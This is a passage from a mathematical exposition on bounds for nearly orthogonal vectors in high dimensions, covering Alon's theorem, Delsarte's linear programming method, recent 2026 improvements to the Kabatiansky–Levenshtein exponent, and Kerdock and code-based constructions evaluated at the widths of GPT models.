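| 0.1 | 3.16 | 25 | 7 × 10⁵⁰ |
| 0.2 | 6.32 | 112 | 5 × 10¹⁵⁶ |

### Linear, polynomial and exponential growth

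The bound behaves in three different ways as n grows, depending on how the tolerance compares with 1/√n.

If ε = c/√n for a constant c below 1, at most about n/(1 − c²) vectors fit, so the count grows linearly with n. If ε is below 1/n, no more than n vectors fit, the same as with exact orthogonality, because any n + 1 vectors have a coherence of at least 1/n. A regular simplex centered at the origin, the n-dimensional version of the equilateral triangle and the tetrahedron, has exactly this coherence.

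If ε = c/√n for a constant c of at least 1, the bound is polynomial in n. For large n, D is close to nᵗ/t!, so Dε²ᵗ is close to c²ᵗ/t!, and the smallest t that brings this below 1 gives a bound proportional to nᵗ. At c = 1, t = 2 is enough, and the bound is (n + 1)². Sets built from error-correcting codes reach the order of n² vectors in some dimensions. As c grows, the exponent t grows like e·c².

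If ε stays fixed as n grows, t must grow in proportion to n, and the upper bound becomes exponential. The lower bound of exp(nε²/2) is useful in this range. It exceeds n only when ε is above √(2 ln n/n), which is 0.118 in 1,000 dimensions. The familiar claim that exponentially many directions fit therefore holds for a fixed tolerance. If the tolerance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it would if we required directions closer to perpendicular than random ones are, exponential growth is impossible.

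### Alon's theorem

For the exponential range, we want a formula that doesn't involve t. Alon proved one in 2003: there is a constant c such that N vectors with a tolerance between 1/√N and 1/2 need

n ≥ c ln N/(ε² ln(1/ε)).

Equivalently, N is at most exp(C nε² ln(1/ε)), where C is 1/c. Terence Tao called this result a "cheap version" of the Kabatjanskii–Levenstein bound in the title of a blog post. The 1978 bound uses linear programming and has a better constant.

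To make the powered cosines negligible, we choose t to be the largest whole number no greater than ln N/(2 ln(1/ε)). This t is at least 1 because ε ≥ 1/√N. We then keep only M = ⌊ε⁻²ᵗ⌋ of the vectors, which is possible because ε⁻²ᵗ ≤ N.

1. After we raise the cosines to the power t, their squares are at most ε²ᵗ, which is at most 1/M. The squares in the whole powered table then add up to less than 2M, so the rank inequality gives D > M/2.
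2. A standard estimate of binomial coefficients gives D ≤ (e(n + t)/t)ᵗ. Rounding down loses at most half, so M/2 is at least ε⁻²ᵗ/4.
3. We combine the two and take the t-th root, which gives e(n + t)/t ≥ 1/(4ε²). For ε up to 0.2, it follows that n ≥ t/(8eε²).
4. Rounding t down also loses at most half, so t ≥ ln N/(4 ln(1/ε)). Substituting this gives n ≥ ln N/(87ε² ln(1/ε)).

So c = 1/87 works for tolerances up to 0.2. Alon leaves the constant unspecified, and this value is poor because each rounding step loosens the bound. With the best choice of t, the exponent of the upper bound for small ε is about 2e·ε² ln(1/ε), so the coefficient is about 5.4 instead of 87.

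Alon also describes a way to improve the constant by roughly another factor of 4. The argument works for any polynomial of degree t that equals 1 at 1, so we can replace the power with the one that stays closest to zero between −ε and ε. This is a rescaled Chebyshev polynomial, and its largest value on the interval is about 2(ε/2)ᵗ instead of εᵗ. In 1,000 dimensions at a tolerance of 0.2, this change lowers the upper bound from 5 × 10¹⁵⁶ to about 10⁵⁴ vectors, while greedy choice guarantees 5.8 × 10⁹.

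### The missing logarithm

The exponents of the lower and upper bounds both contain ε², but the upper bound's has an extra factor of ln(1/ε). Even with Chebyshev polynomials, the upper exponent is about e·ln(2/ε) times the lower one. This ratio is about 8 at a tolerance of 0.1 and 14 at 0.01, and it grows without limit as ε shrinks.

The logarithm enters the proof through D. With t near e·nε², there are roughly (1/ε²)ᵗ ways to choose t coordinates out of n, and the logarithm of that number is 2t ln(1/ε). For the number of vectors to be near D, their tensor powers would have to come close to filling a space of D dimensions. But the tensor powers of unit vectors form a surface of only n − 1 dimensions within that space, and the proof ignores this restriction. It also treats every pair as if its cosine were as large as the tolerance permits, whereas in a large random set nearly all cosines are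 much smaller. Either simplification could introduce an unnecessary factor of ln(1/ε), although nobody has shown that the factor is unnecessary.

The logarithmic factor is necessary for small tolerances. Without it, the bound would be N ≤ exp(C nε²), which at ε = 1/√n is the constant exp(C). But a perpendicular basis has n vectors and satisfies any tolerance, so the bound without the logarithm can hold only when nε² is at least (ln n)/C, which means ε is at least of the order of √((ln n)/n). Alon makes the corresponding remark for ε = 1/√N. He says the main open problem is whether the logarithm can be dropped when N is sufficiently large compared with 1/ε, and adds that the Chebyshev improvement does not help answer this.

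Alon's theorem implies that N + 1 points whose distances all lie between 1 and 1 + ε need at least a constant times ln N/(ε² ln(1/ε)) dimensions, so the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma is within a factor of ln(1/ε) of optimal even for this simple set. Larsen and Nelson later removed that factor for the lemma as a whole when ε is at least N^(−0.49). *Optimal compression of approximate inner products and dimension reduction* (Alon and Klartag, 2016) gave another proof and extended the result to tolerances down to 2/√N, where the number of dimensions needed is on the order of ln(2 + ε²N)/ε². These later results concern the lemma as a whole, so they don't settle whether the factor can be removed for the simple set.

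Their proof counts the bits needed to record all the inner products of N points to within an error of ε. Some families contain so many distinguishable sets of points that vectors with fewer dimensions than the bound could not represent them all, so at least one set needs that many dimensions. That set may not be a perpendicular basis, which is the case that matters for almost-orthogonal vectors and might be easier to compress.

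The more precise results near n do not settle the matter either. Bukh and Cox keep the number of extra vectors fixed while n grows, and Balla's bound is for one-sided sets at tolerances well below 1/√n. *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025) uses these bounds to show that filling in missing entries of a low-rank table is computationally hard, and it still states Alon's theorem with the factor of ln(1/ε).

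## The sharpest upper bounds: linear programming from 1978 to 2026

The exponent in Alon's upper bound is larger than the one greedy choice guarantees by a factor of ln(1/ε). The best known upper bounds come from a more flexible version of the same argument. Philippe Delsarte introduced this version for binary codes in the early 1970s, and he, Jean-Marie Goethals and Johan Seidel extended it to the sphere in 1977. In 1978 Grigory Kabatiansky and Vladimir Levenshtein used it to obtain an exponent that nobody lowered until August 2026.

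### Delsarte's inequality

For any N unit vectors in n dimensions, the rank inequality implies that the squared cosines add up to at least N²/n over all N² ordered pairs, counting each vector paired with itself. So if we define G₂(t) = (nt² − 1)/(n − 1) and add up G₂ of the cosine over all pairs, the total is never negative. The Gegenbauer polynomials all have this property, and there is one of each degree. The first four are

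G₀ = 1, G₁ = t, G₂ = (nt² − 1)/(n − 1), G₃ = ((n + 2)t³ − 3t)/(n − 1).

Each equals 1 at t = 1. Apart from G₀, each averages to 0 when t is the cosine between two random directions.

The totals are never negative because each one is a sum of squares. For every degree j, there are finitely many functions e₁, …, e_d on the sphere, called spherical harmonics, such that

G_j(x·y) = (e₁(x)e₁(y) + … + e_d(x)e_d(y))/d

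for all unit vectors x and y. For j = 1, the functions are the n coordinates multiplied by √n, and the formula is just the definition of the inner product. If we add up the right-hand side over all pairs from a set, each function e contributes the square of its own total over the set, divided by d.

Delsarte's method combines these polynomials into one,

F(t) = f₀ + f₁G₁(t) + … + f_mG_m(t),

which must pass two tests. First, f₀ must be positive and no other coefficient may be negative. Second, F(t) must be at most 0 at every cosine t that the set is allowed to contain. Any such F proves that N ≤ F(1)/f₀.

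To see why, we add up F over all N² pairs. The N pairs of a vector with itself contribute F(1) each, and every other pair contributes at most 0, so the total is at most N·F(1). The total is also at least f₀N², because the constant term contributes f₀N² and the other terms contribute at least 0. Dividing f₀N² ≤ N·F(1) by f₀N gives the bound.

The coefficient f₀ is the average of F over random pairs of directions, because all the other terms average to 0. In high dimensions, nearly all random pairs have cosines close to 0, where F can't be positive. F must therefore be large at the rare cosines outside the allowed range to keep its average above 0, while F(1) should be as small as possible. If we fix f₀ = 1, finding the best coefficients means minimizing a sum under linear constraints, which is why the method is called linear programming. The method works for any set of allowed cosines, and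 *Levenshtein-type bounds for (a,b)-avoiding spherical codes* (2026) traces this generality back to the 1977 paper.

### Three polynomials that work

Under the two-sided condition, the simplest choice is F(t) = t² − ε², which is at most 0 exactly when t is between −ε and ε. Rearranging the formula for G₂ gives t² = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n)G₂(t), so

F(t) = (1/n − ε²) + ((n − 1)/n)G₂(t).

The coefficient of G₂ is positive, and f₀ = 1/n − ε² is positive as long as ε is below 1/√n. Since F(1) = 1 − ε², we get

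N ≤ (1 − ε²)/(1/n − ε²) = n(1 − ε²)/(1 − nε²),

which is the Welch bound again.

The next even power, F(t) = t⁴ − ε⁴, gives a tighter upper bound than the rank argument. Every power of t is a combination of Gegenbauer polynomials without negative coefficients, so this F works as long as its average, f₀, is positive. The average fourth power of a random cosine is 3/(n(n + 2)). In 1,000 dimensions at a tolerance of 0.035, this gives f₀ = 1.49 × 10⁻⁶ and at most 670,000 vectors. The rank argument applied to squared cosines gave 2.0 million because it used only the dimension of the space of squared vectors, which guarantees an average fourth power of at least 2/(n(n + 1)).

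For some spherical codes, the method gives the exact maximum. In eight dimensions with all angles at least 60°, we can take

F(t) = (t − ½) t² (t + ½)² (t + 1).

F(t) is at most 0 for t from −1 to ½, because only the first factor can be negative there, and its Gegenbauer coefficients are all positive. F(1) is ½ × 9/4 × 2 = 9/4. To find f₀, we multiply out F and drop the odd powers, which average 0. This leaves t⁶ + t⁴/4 − t²/8. In eight dimensions the averages of t², t⁴ and t⁶ are 1/8, 3/80 and 1/64, so f₀ is 1/64 + 3/320 − 1/64 = 3/320. The bound, F(1)/f₀, is therefore 240. The shortest vectors of the E₈ lattice, a highly symmetric grid of points in eight dimensions, give 240 directions that meet the condition, so 240 is the maximum. Such exact answers are rare, and in high dimensions the bound is far larger than any set of directions that mathematicians can construct.

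### The Kabatiansky–Levenshtein exponent

To get a good bound at a fixed angle as n grows, the degree of F has to grow in proportion to n. Kabatiansky and Levenshtein found suitable polynomials and proved that a spherical code with minimum angle θ has an exponent of at most

(1 + sin θ)/(2 sin θ) × ln[(1 + sin θ)/(2 sin θ)] − (1 − sin θ)/(2 sin θ) × ln[(1 − sin θ)/(2 sin θ)].

The formula is easier to interpret if we write a = (1 − sin θ)/(2 sin θ). It then becomes H(a), where

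H(u) = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) − u ln u.

The spherical harmonics of degree up to u·n form a space whose dimension grows like e^(H(u)·n). The theorem therefore limits the number of vectors to about the dimension of this space at u = a. Smaller angles need a higher degree, so the bound allows more vectors.

At a small tolerance, sin θ = √(1 − ε²) is about 1 − ε²/2, so a is about ε²/4. Since H(a) is close to a ln(1/a) + a when a is small, the exponent is approximately

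(ε²/2)(ln(2/ε) + ½).

Shannon's lower exponent is about ε²/2, so the upper exponent is larger by a factor of ln(2/ε) + ½. This factor is about 3.5 at ε = 0.1 and 5.8 at ε = 0.01. Alon's argument with Chebyshev polynomials gave about 8 and 14. The better polynomials have removed a constant factor of about e, but not the logarithm.

For angles below about 63°, a further step improves the bound. If a code is large, some cap of the sphere contains many of its vectors, and projecting these onto a sphere of one dimension fewer gives a code with a larger minimum angle. Replacing the cosine s with a smaller cosine t in this way adds ½ ln((1 − t)/(1 − s)) to the exponent, so the step helps only when the larger angle lowers the exponent by more than that. At 60°, it lowers the exponent from 0.27824 to 0.27791. It doesn't help at angles closer to 90°, including those between almost-orthogonal vectors.

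### August 2026: a subspace for each vector

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI released proofs of ten mathematical results that an unreleased model had generated. The second chapter of OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science* lowers the Kabatiansky–Levenshtein exponent at every angle strictly between 0° and 90°, including the values obtained with the cap step. It also lowers the corresponding 1977 exponent for binary codes. The first chapter uses a related method to show that packings of equal balls in n dimensions have density at most about 2^(−0.6044n), compared with 2^(−0.5991n) in the 1978 bound.

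*Comments on the Recent Improvements of the MRRW Bounds* (Barg, 2026) gives the clearest account of the idea. MRRW are the initials of the four people who proved the 1977 bound. Barg describes the older proofs as attaching a line to each codeword and the new ones as attaching a whole subspace. He works through the binary case, but the counting argument is the same on the sphere.

We choose a space of functions of dimension D. To each unit vector x we attach a d-dimensional subspace of it, in such a way that rotating x rotates the subspace with it. Let P_x be the matrix that projects onto the subspace of x, and let K(x, y) be the trace of P_xP_y, which measures how much two subspaces overlap. K is never negative, it equals d when x = y, and it depends only on the cosine t between x and y. Delsarte's polynomial is F = (t − s)K. Its sum over all pairs from a code of N vectors has an upper and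 a lower limit:

1. A vector paired with itself contributes (1 − s)d. Any other pair has t ≤ s and so contributes at most 0. The sum is therefore at most N(1 − s)d.
2. The construction comes with a number Λ for which the sum of (t − Λ)K is never negative. The sum of (t − s)K is therefore at least Λ − s times the sum of K.
3. The sum of K is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix ΣP_x. This matrix has trace Nd and rank at most D, so the rank inequality shows that the sum of K is at least N²d²/D.

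If Λ is larger than s, these combine to give

N ≤ (1 − s)/(Λ − s) × D/d.

If the subspaces were exactly perpendicular, at most D/d of them would fit. The first factor in the bound allows for their overlap. With d = 1 we attach a line to each vector, and the best choice of functions gives the Kabatiansky–Levenshtein exponent. Making d exponentially large divides the bound by an exponentially large number, but it also lowers Λ, so we need a larger D to keep Λ above s.

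On the sphere, OpenAI's simplest version uses functions of degree up to an, so D grows like e to the power H(a)n. The subspace for x consists of copies of the harmonics of degree bn on the sphere of directions perpendicular to x, so d grows like e to the power H(b)n. The exponent is then H(a) − H(b), provided that

2(a − b)(1 + a + b)/((1 + 2a)√(a(1 + a))) > s.

At b = 0 and the smallest possible a, this is the 1978 bound. If we increase b slightly, a and H(a) have to increase roughly in proportion. But H(b) grows like b ln(1/b), which has an infinite slope at b = 0. So for any angle, a small enough positive b increases H(b) by more than H(a), which lowers the bound.

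For example, at 60° the classical choice is a = 0.0774 and b = 0, which gives 0.27824. If we take b = 0.004, then a has to be 0.0864. H(a) rises to 0.30149, but subtracting H(b) = 0.02609 leaves 0.27540, which is below 0.27791, the best value before August. OpenAI also describes a sequence of more elaborate subspaces, each giving a strictly lower exponent. The second level lowers the value at 60° to 0.27491.

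The improvement almost disappears near 90°. For a small tolerance ε, a has to increase by about 2b, and the best b and the resulting drop in the exponent are both about ε⁴/16. The exponent is on the order of ε² ln(1/ε), so the relative improvement goes to zero with ε. At a tolerance of 0.1, it is about 0.03%, which lowers eʳⁿ by only 0.6% in 1,000 dimensions.

Barg recalls that he and David Jaffe computed the best Delsarte bounds for binary codes numerically in 2001. Their precision was too low to show a gain this small, so their results suggested that the 1977 bound was already the best the method could give. An earlier theoretical search had considered only polynomials of the form t − s times a single square, whereas the new ones multiply t − s by a sum of d² squares. Barg calls the improvement "small but conceptually important", and says that, if OpenAI's account of the work is accurate,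 the idea of moving subspaces came from the model.

### The concurrent proof, and who has checked what

Omar Alrabiah and Venkatesan Guruswami improved the binary bounds at the same time by a different method, in *Binary code rate bounds via classical–quantum channels* (2026). They send each bit of a codeword through a channel that outputs a quantum state. If a receiver can recover the bits well enough, the code can't contain more information than the channel can carry, which limits the code's size. Barg shows that their first bound and OpenAI's simplest binary bound are the same function. The quantum state of each codeword is concentrated on a subspace whose dimension has the same exponent as that of the subspace in OpenAI's proof.

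In terms of vectors, these results cover sets in which every coordinate is ±1/√n. At a maximum cosine of 0.1, the upper bound in Barg's table decreases from 0.025266 to 0.025257 bits per dimension, again about 0.03%. Two independent proofs make the binary result very credible, but Alrabiah and Guruswami's theorem does not cover vectors with arbitrary coordinates, so the spherical result needs its own checks.

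OpenAI says in its announcement of the same title that the model generated the mathematical arguments, that people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and that the company takes responsibility for their correctness. The model also wrote a version of each proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. If a Lean proof passes, the formal statement follows from the axioms, and a human reader only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. OpenAI also published the model's reconstruction of how it arrived at each proof. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogged about the release the same day, considered this reasonably transparent but wanted to see the prompts, and noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems the model had failed to solve. Readers can check the proofs without this information, but it matters for judging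 the model's ability.

Laarhoven (2026), in *A Note on Sphere Packing Bounds for Tuple Lattice Sieving*, uses the spherical bound to limit how many vectors certain algorithms for finding short lattice vectors have to store. At 60°, he replaces the old value of 0.400944 bits per dimension with 0.396602. He computes this number from explicit parameters but takes the theorem from OpenAI's manuscript, so his paper does not independently check the proof. The wider public heard mainly about the first chapter's result on packing balls. In September, Murtagh's Scientific American article, *OpenAI cracks the hidden math that keeps your texts from turning to gibberish*, described that result as breaking a 48-year-old barrier.

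### The exact exponent of Delsarte's method

OpenAI's sequence of ever lower exponents raised the question of where it ends. In his preprint of October 13, 2026, Salmon states the exact exponent that Delsarte's method gives when F is the best possible polynomial. His formula uses the complete elliptic integrals

K(κ) = ∫₀^(π/2) dt/√(1 − κ² sin² t) and E(κ) = ∫₀^(π/2) √(1 − κ² sin² t) dt.

For each κ between 0 and 1, let κ′ = √(1 − κ²). We write K and E for the values at κ, and K′ and E′ for the values at κ′. The cosine s and the exponent r are then

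s = (K − E)/(κK),

r = ½ + ½ ln(K/π) + ¼ ln κ + K((1 + κ²)K′ − 2E′)/(2π).

To find the exponent for a given cosine, we solve the first equation for κ and substitute it into the second. The table compares the results with the older upper bound and with Shannon's lower bound, all in nats per dimension.

| Largest cosine | Smallest angle | Kabatiansky–Levenshtein (1978) | Exact Delsarte exponent (Salmon) | Reduction | Shannon's lower bound |
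|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 84.3° | 0.01760 | 0.01759 | 0.03% | 0.00503 |
| 0.25 | 75.5° | 0.08394 | 0.08371 | 0.27% | 0.03227 |
| 0.50 | 60° | 0.27791 | 0.27490 | 1.08% | 0.14384 |

At a cosine of 0.10, the best possible polynomial still gives an exponent 3.5 times Shannon's. OpenAI's first level already agrees with Salmon's value there to eight decimal places, so a better choice of subspaces couldn't noticeably improve the bound. For small ε, the leading terms of Salmon's formula are (ε²/2)(ln(2/ε) + ½), the same as in 1978. So if his theorem is correct, Delsarte's method can't remove the factor of ln(1/ε). To close the gap between the upper and lower bounds, somebody would have to find a different method of proof or, if the factor belongs there, much larger sets of vectors than greedy choice guarantees.

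The upper half of Salmon's proof extends OpenAI's construction and finds the best subspaces, and the lower half shows that no polynomial does better. For the lower half, suppose we scale F so that its average over random directions is 1. Its positive part must then outweigh its negative part, so more than half of the average of |F| comes from cosines above s. Such cosines are exponentially rare, so F must be very large there. Salmon uses potential theory, the mathematics of electric and gravitational fields, to limit how far a polynomial with non-negative coefficients can concentrate on these cosines when F(1) is small. A crude version of the estimate shows only that the exponent can't be below Shannon's, while the full version matches the upper half exactly.

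The theorem uses the one-sided condition. The two-sided condition also lets F be positive at cosines below −ε, so more polynomials are available, but the exponent stays the same. We can replace F(t) with (F(t) + F(−t))/2, which still passes both tests and gives a bound at least as good. By symmetry, half of the positive part then lies above ε, so those cosines contribute more than a quarter of the average of |F|. Salmon's argument works with a quarter in place of a half.

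The upper half of Salmon's proof relies on several of OpenAI's lemmas, so an error in those could affect it too. The lower half doesn't use them, so it can be used to check OpenAI's result, because a claimed Delsarte bound below Salmon's value would contradict the lower half. In Salmon's tables, every value from OpenAI's construction is at or above that limit. Salmon thanks Barg, Henry Cohn and Alex Samorodnitsky for comments and supplies code for the numbers. He also reports that AI models contributed substantially to the argument and that he prepared the draft with one. The paper is a new preprint, so its exact formula deserves more caution than the 1978 bound, which mathematicians have studied for decades.

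The broader conclusion doesn't depend on the new proof, because Samorodnitsky showed in 2004 that, at a cosine of 0.10, Delsarte's method can't give an exponent below 0.01131, which is more than twice Shannon's exponent and halfway between it and the Kabatiansky–Levenshtein exponent. The method could therefore close at most half the gap between the two, and Salmon's theorem lowers that limit to about 0.05% of the gap at this cosine.

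Other methods can do better in special cases. Salmon cites a result by Kominers on the vectors of minimum length in a lattice, whose directions are always at least 60° apart. The exponent for these vectors is 0.27421, below the 0.27490 that Delsarte's method gives for any set of vectors at least 60° apart. Christine Bachoc and Frank Vallentin developed a method that uses the cosines among three vectors at a time instead of two. It has improved the upper bounds in particular dimensions, but nobody has yet used it to lower the exponent for general spherical codes.

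## Counts at the widths of real models

In 12,288 dimensions, the width of GPT-3, greedy choice guarantees 9 × 10²⁷ directions at a tolerance of 0.1. In 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small, it guarantees only 182 at the same tolerance, fewer than the 768 in a perpendicular basis. A specially constructed set in 768 dimensions has more than a thousand times as many directions as greedy choice guarantees, at an even stricter tolerance. Estimates based only on the asymptotic exponents can be wrong by even larger factors.

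### What the general bounds give

The table applies the earlier bounds to three widths. Here σ is the fraction of the sphere that lies too close to a given vector to meet the tolerance. Drawing all the vectors at random in one attempt can work for up to about 1/√σ vectors, and choosing them greedily guarantees 1/(2σ).

| Dimension n | Tolerance ε | In units of 1/√n | One random draw | Greedy choice | Upper bound |
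|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.0156 (1/64) | 0.43 | 2 | 2 | 945 |
| 768 | 0.05 | 1.4 | 3 | 6 | 549,000 |
| 768 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 19 | 182 | 2.3 × 10¹² |
| 768 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 9,500 | 45 million | 5.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 4,096 | 0.0156 (1/64) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 8,392,704 |
| 4,096 | 0.05 | 3.2 | 38 | 731 | 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 4,096 | 0.1 | 6.4 | 119,000 | 7.1 billion | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| 4,096 | 0.2 | 12.8 | 8.0 × 10¹⁸ | 3.2 × 10³⁷ | 1.5 × 10¹¹⁸ |
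| 12,288 | 0.0156 (1/64) | 1.7 | 5 | 12 | 3.1 × 10¹¹ |
| 12,288 | 0.05 | 5.5 | 8,300 | 34 million | 2.4 × 10⁴³ |
| 12,288 | 0.1 | 11.1 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 9.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.6 × 10¹¹³ |
| 12,288 | 0.2 | 22.2 | 2.1 × 10⁵⁵ | 2.3 × 10¹¹⁰ | 6 × 10³²⁹ |

The guarantees depend mainly on the third column. A tolerance of 0.2 in 768 dimensions and one of 0.05 in 12,288 dimensions are both 5.5 standard deviations of a random cosine, and greedy choice guarantees tens of millions of vectors in both cases. To halve the tolerance and keep roughly the same guarantee, we need four times as many dimensions.

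In half of the rows, greedy choice guarantees fewer than n vectors, so a perpendicular basis, which has n, is better. The usual formula, exp(nε²/2), is weaker still, and gives 47 vectors at n = 768 and ε = 0.1. At this tolerance, greedy choice overtakes the basis at about 1,100 dimensions. Luisto calculates that the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma needs at least 29,748 dimensions to do the same. That calculation keeps only the positive cosines within the tolerance. Including negative cosines raises the figure to about 37,100.

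Most of the upper bounds come from a rule that Levenshtein obtained with Delsarte's method. For any whole number j, at most C(n + j − 1, j) directions fit if the tolerance is no larger than the largest root of the degree-j Gegenbauer polynomial for n + 2 dimensions. In eight dimensions with j = 3, for example, the root is ½ and the limit is C(10, 3) = 120, which matches the 120 opposite pairs formed by the 240 vectors of the E₈ example. At n = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the smallest j that meets the condition is 16, so the limit is C(4,111, 16), or about 3 × 10⁴⁴.

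For some of the small tolerances, a single simple polynomial does better. With F(t) = t²(t² − ε²), Delsarte's method gives

N ≤ n(n + 2)(1 − ε²)/(3 − (n + 2)ε²),

as long as the denominator is positive. This is the source of the 549,000 in the table, and at ε = 1/√n it simplifies to exactly n(n + 2)/2.

All of these limits are much tighter than one based only on area. Luisto computes how many non-overlapping caps could fit on the sphere if they covered it with no gaps, and gets 2.5 × 10¹³⁴ for n = 768 and ε = 0.1. The same calculation gives a limit of 10¹¹⁶ for exactly perpendicular directions in 768 dimensions, where the true maximum is 768.

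### Equiangular lines

A direction and its negative lie on the same line through the origin, so a two-sided set of vectors is a set of lines. The lines are equiangular if every pair meets at the same angle. Equiangular sets are natural candidates for small coherence because no pair is closer together than any other. The *Handbook of Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) calls sets with the smallest possible coherence Grassmannian frames, whether or not the angles are all equal.

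At most n(n + 1)/2 equiangular lines fit in n dimensions. To prove this, we choose a unit vector along each of N such lines and square every entry of their Gram matrix, which contains the cosines between them. The resulting matrix has 1s on the diagonal and ε² everywhere else, so it has rank N when ε is below 1. But squaring the cosines of vectors in n dimensions gives a matrix of rank at most n(n + 1)/2, so N can't be larger than that.

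The limit is known to be reached in only a few dimensions. Three directions spaced 120° apart reach it in the plane, and the six diagonals of the icosahedron reach it in three dimensions. *Optimal simplices and codes in projective spaces* (2013) lists the two larger cases, 28 lines in seven dimensions and 276 in 23. In high dimensions, the largest known families have about 2n²/9 lines. In 4,096 dimensions, the limit is 8,390,656 lines.

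A network has no obvious need for equal angles, and it is easier to fit many lines without that requirement. In 4,096 dimensions, one set of lines with two different angles between them is slightly larger than any equiangular set could be.

### Kerdock sets

In four dimensions, for example, the four coordinate axes form one perpendicular basis, and the eight lines through the origin and the points (±½, ±½, ±½, ±½) form two more. One contains the four lines whose points have an even number of minus signs, such as (½, ½, −½, −½), and the other contains the four with an odd number, such as (½, ½, ½, −½). The three bases contain 12 lines in total, and two vectors from different bases always have a cosine of ½ or −½, which is 1/√4 in absolute value. Mathematicians call such bases mutually unbiased.

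The same pattern exists in every dimension that is a power of 4. We label the n = 2ᵐ coordinates with the strings x of m bits, where m is even. Any quadratic polynomial q in these bits with no constant term defines a unit vector. Its coordinate at x is 1/√n if q(x) is even and −1/√n if q(x) is odd.

To compare two such vectors, let q be the difference of their polynomials. Their cosine is S/n, where S counts the strings with q(x) even minus those with q(x) odd. We can find the size of S by squaring it and pairing each x with x + y:

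S² = Σ_y (−1)^q(y) × Σ_x (−1)^B(x,y), where B(x, y) = q(x + y) − q(x) − q(y).

For a given y, the inner sum is n if B(x, y) is even for every x. Otherwise the even and odd cases cancel and the sum is 0. If r is the number of strings y for which B(x, y) is even for every x, then S² is either 0 or rn.

If the two polynomials differ only in their linear terms, half of the values of q are odd, so S is 0 and the vectors are perpendicular. Each choice of quadratic terms therefore gives a complete basis of n vectors, one for each choice of linear terms. For two different bases, the best possible r is 1, which makes every cosine between their vectors ±1/√n. r is 1 when the m × m matrix of B's coefficients, which are all 0 or 1, is invertible.

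We therefore want the largest possible set of such matrices in which the difference between any two is invertible. Calderbank, Cameron and colleagues (1997), in *Z4-Kerdock Codes, Orthogonal Spreads, and Extremal Euclidean Line-Sets*, note that the matrices must all have different first rows. The first entry of that row is always 0, which leaves 2ᵐ⁻¹ = n/2 possible rows, so the set contains at most n/2 matrices. A set that reaches this limit is called a Kerdock set, and one exists for every even m from 4 upwards.

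A Kerdock set gives n/2 bases. The coordinate axes can be added as one more basis, because each axis has a cosine of ±1/√n with every vector of signs. The total is n(n/2 + 1) = n(n + 2)/2 lines, which equals the upper bound from Delsarte's method at ε = 1/√n. Calderbank and colleagues report that Cameron and Seidel built the lines without the axes, and that König later noticed the set was not the largest possible and added the axes. Error Correction Zoo's *Kerdock spherical code* lists n² points because it includes both signs of each vector but leaves out the axes.

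At n = 4,096 the set has 2,049 bases and 8,392,704 lines. The cosine between any two lines is 0 or ±1/64, so every pair is within 0.9° of perpendicular. Greedy choice guarantees only three vectors at that tolerance. The set has the most lines possible at that tolerance, and we rarely know the exact maximum at a real model's width.

### Widths that are not powers of 4

Abdukhalikov, Bannai and Suda (2008), in *Association schemes related to universally optimal configurations*, show that a full collection of n/2 + 1 unbiased bases is equivalent to a binary code with the same distances as Kerdock's. They say it is unknown whether such a code can exist when n is not a power of 2. In many dimensions only a few unbiased bases are possible. Two bases of sign vectors can be unbiased only if √n is a whole number, so no such pair exists for n = 768 or n = 12,288.

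But we can divide the coordinates into blocks and build a separate set in each, with every vector zero outside its own block. Vectors from different blocks are then exactly perpendicular. GPT-3's width is 12,288, which is three times 4,096, so three Kerdock sets give 25,178,112 directions, all within 0.9° of perpendicular to one another.

Unequal blocks do better. When m is odd, no matrix of the required kind is invertible, so r is at least 2, but there are 2ᵐ matrices for which every difference has r = 2. With the coordinate axes added, this gives n² + n lines with cosines of at most √(2/n). A block of 8,192 dimensions therefore holds 67 million lines with cosines of at most 1/64, and a Kerdock set in the remaining 4,096 dimensions brings the total to 75.5 million. In 768 dimensions, blocks of 512 and 256 give 295,680 directions with cosines of at most 1/16, which is within 3.6° of perpendicular.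 Greedy choice guarantees only 182 directions at the looser tolerance of 0.1.

At a tolerance of 0.05, neither block is large enough. For other square dimensions n, *Complex Lines with Restricted Angles* (2013) constructs k + 2 unbiased bases from a Hadamard matrix of order √n (a square table of ±1s with perpendicular rows) and k mutually orthogonal Latin squares of the same order. A Latin square is a grid in which each symbol appears once per row and column, and two are orthogonal if overlaying them produces every pair of symbols. Combinatorialists know at least seven mutually orthogonal Latin squares of order 24, which give nine bases in 576 dimensions, with cosines of at most 1/24, or 0.042. Adding the 192 unused coordinate axes brings the count at n = 768 to 5,376.

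### Larger tolerances: sets from polynomials

If we allow twice the Kerdock cosine, r can be as large as 4. In the 1970s, Delsarte and Goethals constructed collections of matrices that meet this weaker condition. These collections are much larger, with 2²² matrices for m = 12. Each matrix again gives a basis of 4,096 vectors, so 2³⁴, or about 17 billion, directions fit in 4,096 dimensions with cosines of at most 1/32, or within 1.8° of perpendicular. Delsarte's method with F(t) = t⁴(t² − ε²) shows that no more than 23 billion fit at that tolerance, so this set has at least about three quarters of the maximum number of directions.

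The duals of BCH codes, a family of error-correcting codes from around 1960, use polynomials of higher degree. We label the 4,096 coordinates with the elements of the finite field of size 4,096, a number system with addition, multiplication and division. Any three elements a, b and c define a polynomial f(x) = ax + bx³ + cx⁵. A standard map called the trace turns each value f(x) into a bit, which determines whether the coordinate at x is 1/64 or −1/64.

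There are 4,096³ = 2³⁶, or 69 billion, choices of the three coefficients. The inner product of two of the vectors is a sum of signs determined by the difference of their polynomials, which has the same form. By a theorem of André Weil, the absolute value of such a sum is at most (d − 1)√n for a polynomial of odd degree d. Here d is at most 5 and n is 4,096, so no sum exceeds 4 × 64 = 256 in absolute value, and every cosine is at most 256/4,096 = 1/16. Each further odd power of x multiplies the number of vectors by 4,096 and raises the bound on the cosine by 1/32.

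The next table compares these sets with greedy choice at n = 4,096. It lists examples rather than records.

| Largest cosine | Structured set | Number of vectors | Greedy guarantee at that tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 = 0.016 | Kerdock | 8.4 million | 3 |
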